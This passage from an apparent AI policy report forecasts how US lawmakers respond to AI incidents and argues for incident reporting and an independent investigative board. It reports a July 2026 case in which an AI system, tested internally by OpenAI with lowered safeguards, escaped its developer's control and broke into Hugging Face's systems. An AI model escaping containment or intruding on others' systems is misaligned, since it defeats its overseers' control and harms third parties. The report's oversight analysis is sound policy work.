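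**A near miss** is an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, in which a system escapes its developer's control but does little damage. New bills should appear within weeks, many of them written before the incident, and agencies should issue guidance. A binding federal rule on what went wrong is unlikely within two years, which for the intrusion means by 21 July 2028. If Congress has by then required developers to contain models during internal tests, and the sponsors credit the intrusion, near misses matter more than these estimates imply. Several near misses within a few months would be a stronger signal than one. In aviation, two fatal mid-air collisions in April and May 1958 moved Congress to pass the Federal Aviation Act that year.

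**A scandal about concealment** requires documents or a witness showing that a developer hid a danger it knew about. Congress will probably issue subpoenas within three months, and a bill that is already moving will probably become stricter, as the car safety bill did in 1966. Without such a bill, years of hearings and no duty of care are more likely, as happened after the Facebook disclosures. The forecast is wrong if legislators weaken a moving bill after the scandal, or if they write and pass a strict new one within a few months.

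**A capability demonstration** should mostly affect the executive branch. An order, an export control or an informal request to delay a release should follow within three months, and the demonstration itself should not lead to a statute. It would count against this prediction if Congress passed a law before the president acted, or if neither acted. The estimate rests largely on Mythos, so one contrary case should change it a lot.

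Unified government should matter least for the executive's response, because a president can act alone, and most for how strict a statute is, though 41 senators could still block a bill. Countries where the government controls parliament could move much faster than either column suggests if the rule is short, as Australia did when it passed a law 20 days after the Christchurch attack.

### What to have ready

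Bills need to cover more than the last incident. Most drafts from summer 2026 concerned what developers may release and when the government may stop them, but the intrusion happened during an internal test. Several short drafts on different failures would be more useful than one long bill, because Congress can add a short clause to a bill that is already advancing, as it did with premarket review in 1938. A draft also needs supporters. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on tracking AI incidents on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, while AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors.

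*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts, citing the commission that investigated September 11. That commission reported long after the Patriot Act passed, so the better precedent is Edward Curtis's 1957 report on air traffic, which was ready before the collisions of 1958. A commission on AI would be most useful if it finished its work before the next serious incident.

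Incident reporting has large gaps. California's law covers a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, and New York copied the definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, reports that Californian officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below their threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learned with competitors.

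Kara would make developers report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and preserve specified records. He would also require better ways to identify which AI agent did what. This would have helped in July, when Hugging Face did not know for days whose agent had broken in. Developers would have to plan repairs, and regulators would check that they made them. He suggests a trial of safe harbours to encourage early and honest reports. These protect a company from some penalties if it reports its own mistakes. NASA has run a similar arrangement for American aviation since the 1970s.

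Reports are useful only if someone analyses them properly. Car makers sent NHTSA the reports that the 2000 tyre law required, and the agency still missed GM's ignition switch defect. Reports from frontier developers would also leave out many agents built on open models. Matias and Zhang note that half of the agent tools people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed for unconstrained environments, and often no single company knows what happens to them.

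In the autumn of 2026 the federal government was still relying mostly on voluntary measures. Hoefer reports that in October three agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for handling incidents. The White House told developers that they must disclose incidents, but it is unclear what would happen to a developer that refused.

The intrusion shows why people want an independent investigator. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, each examined it, but only as far as OpenAI allowed. In a September letter, the Office of Representative Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. A coalition of AI policy groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). By September, experts were calling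 for a new federal agency to conduct such investigations (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from November.

Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that such a board could find the cause of an AI failure, since nobody can read a model's reasons from its weights. But an investigator could have established much of what went wrong in July without understanding the models. Casar's letter mentions poor isolation of the test environment and flawed security practices, and OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test.

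An AI board would need the power to demand logs, and a statute to protect it. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, rested on an executive order and could not compel anyone to testify, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members. The NTSB has both a statute and subpoena power. In February 2026, its members wrote to the House committees considering the ALERT Act that the bill would leave out many of the Board's recommendations on the Washington collision (NTSB, 2026). An AI board could do the same when Congress responds to an incident with a law that deals with something else.
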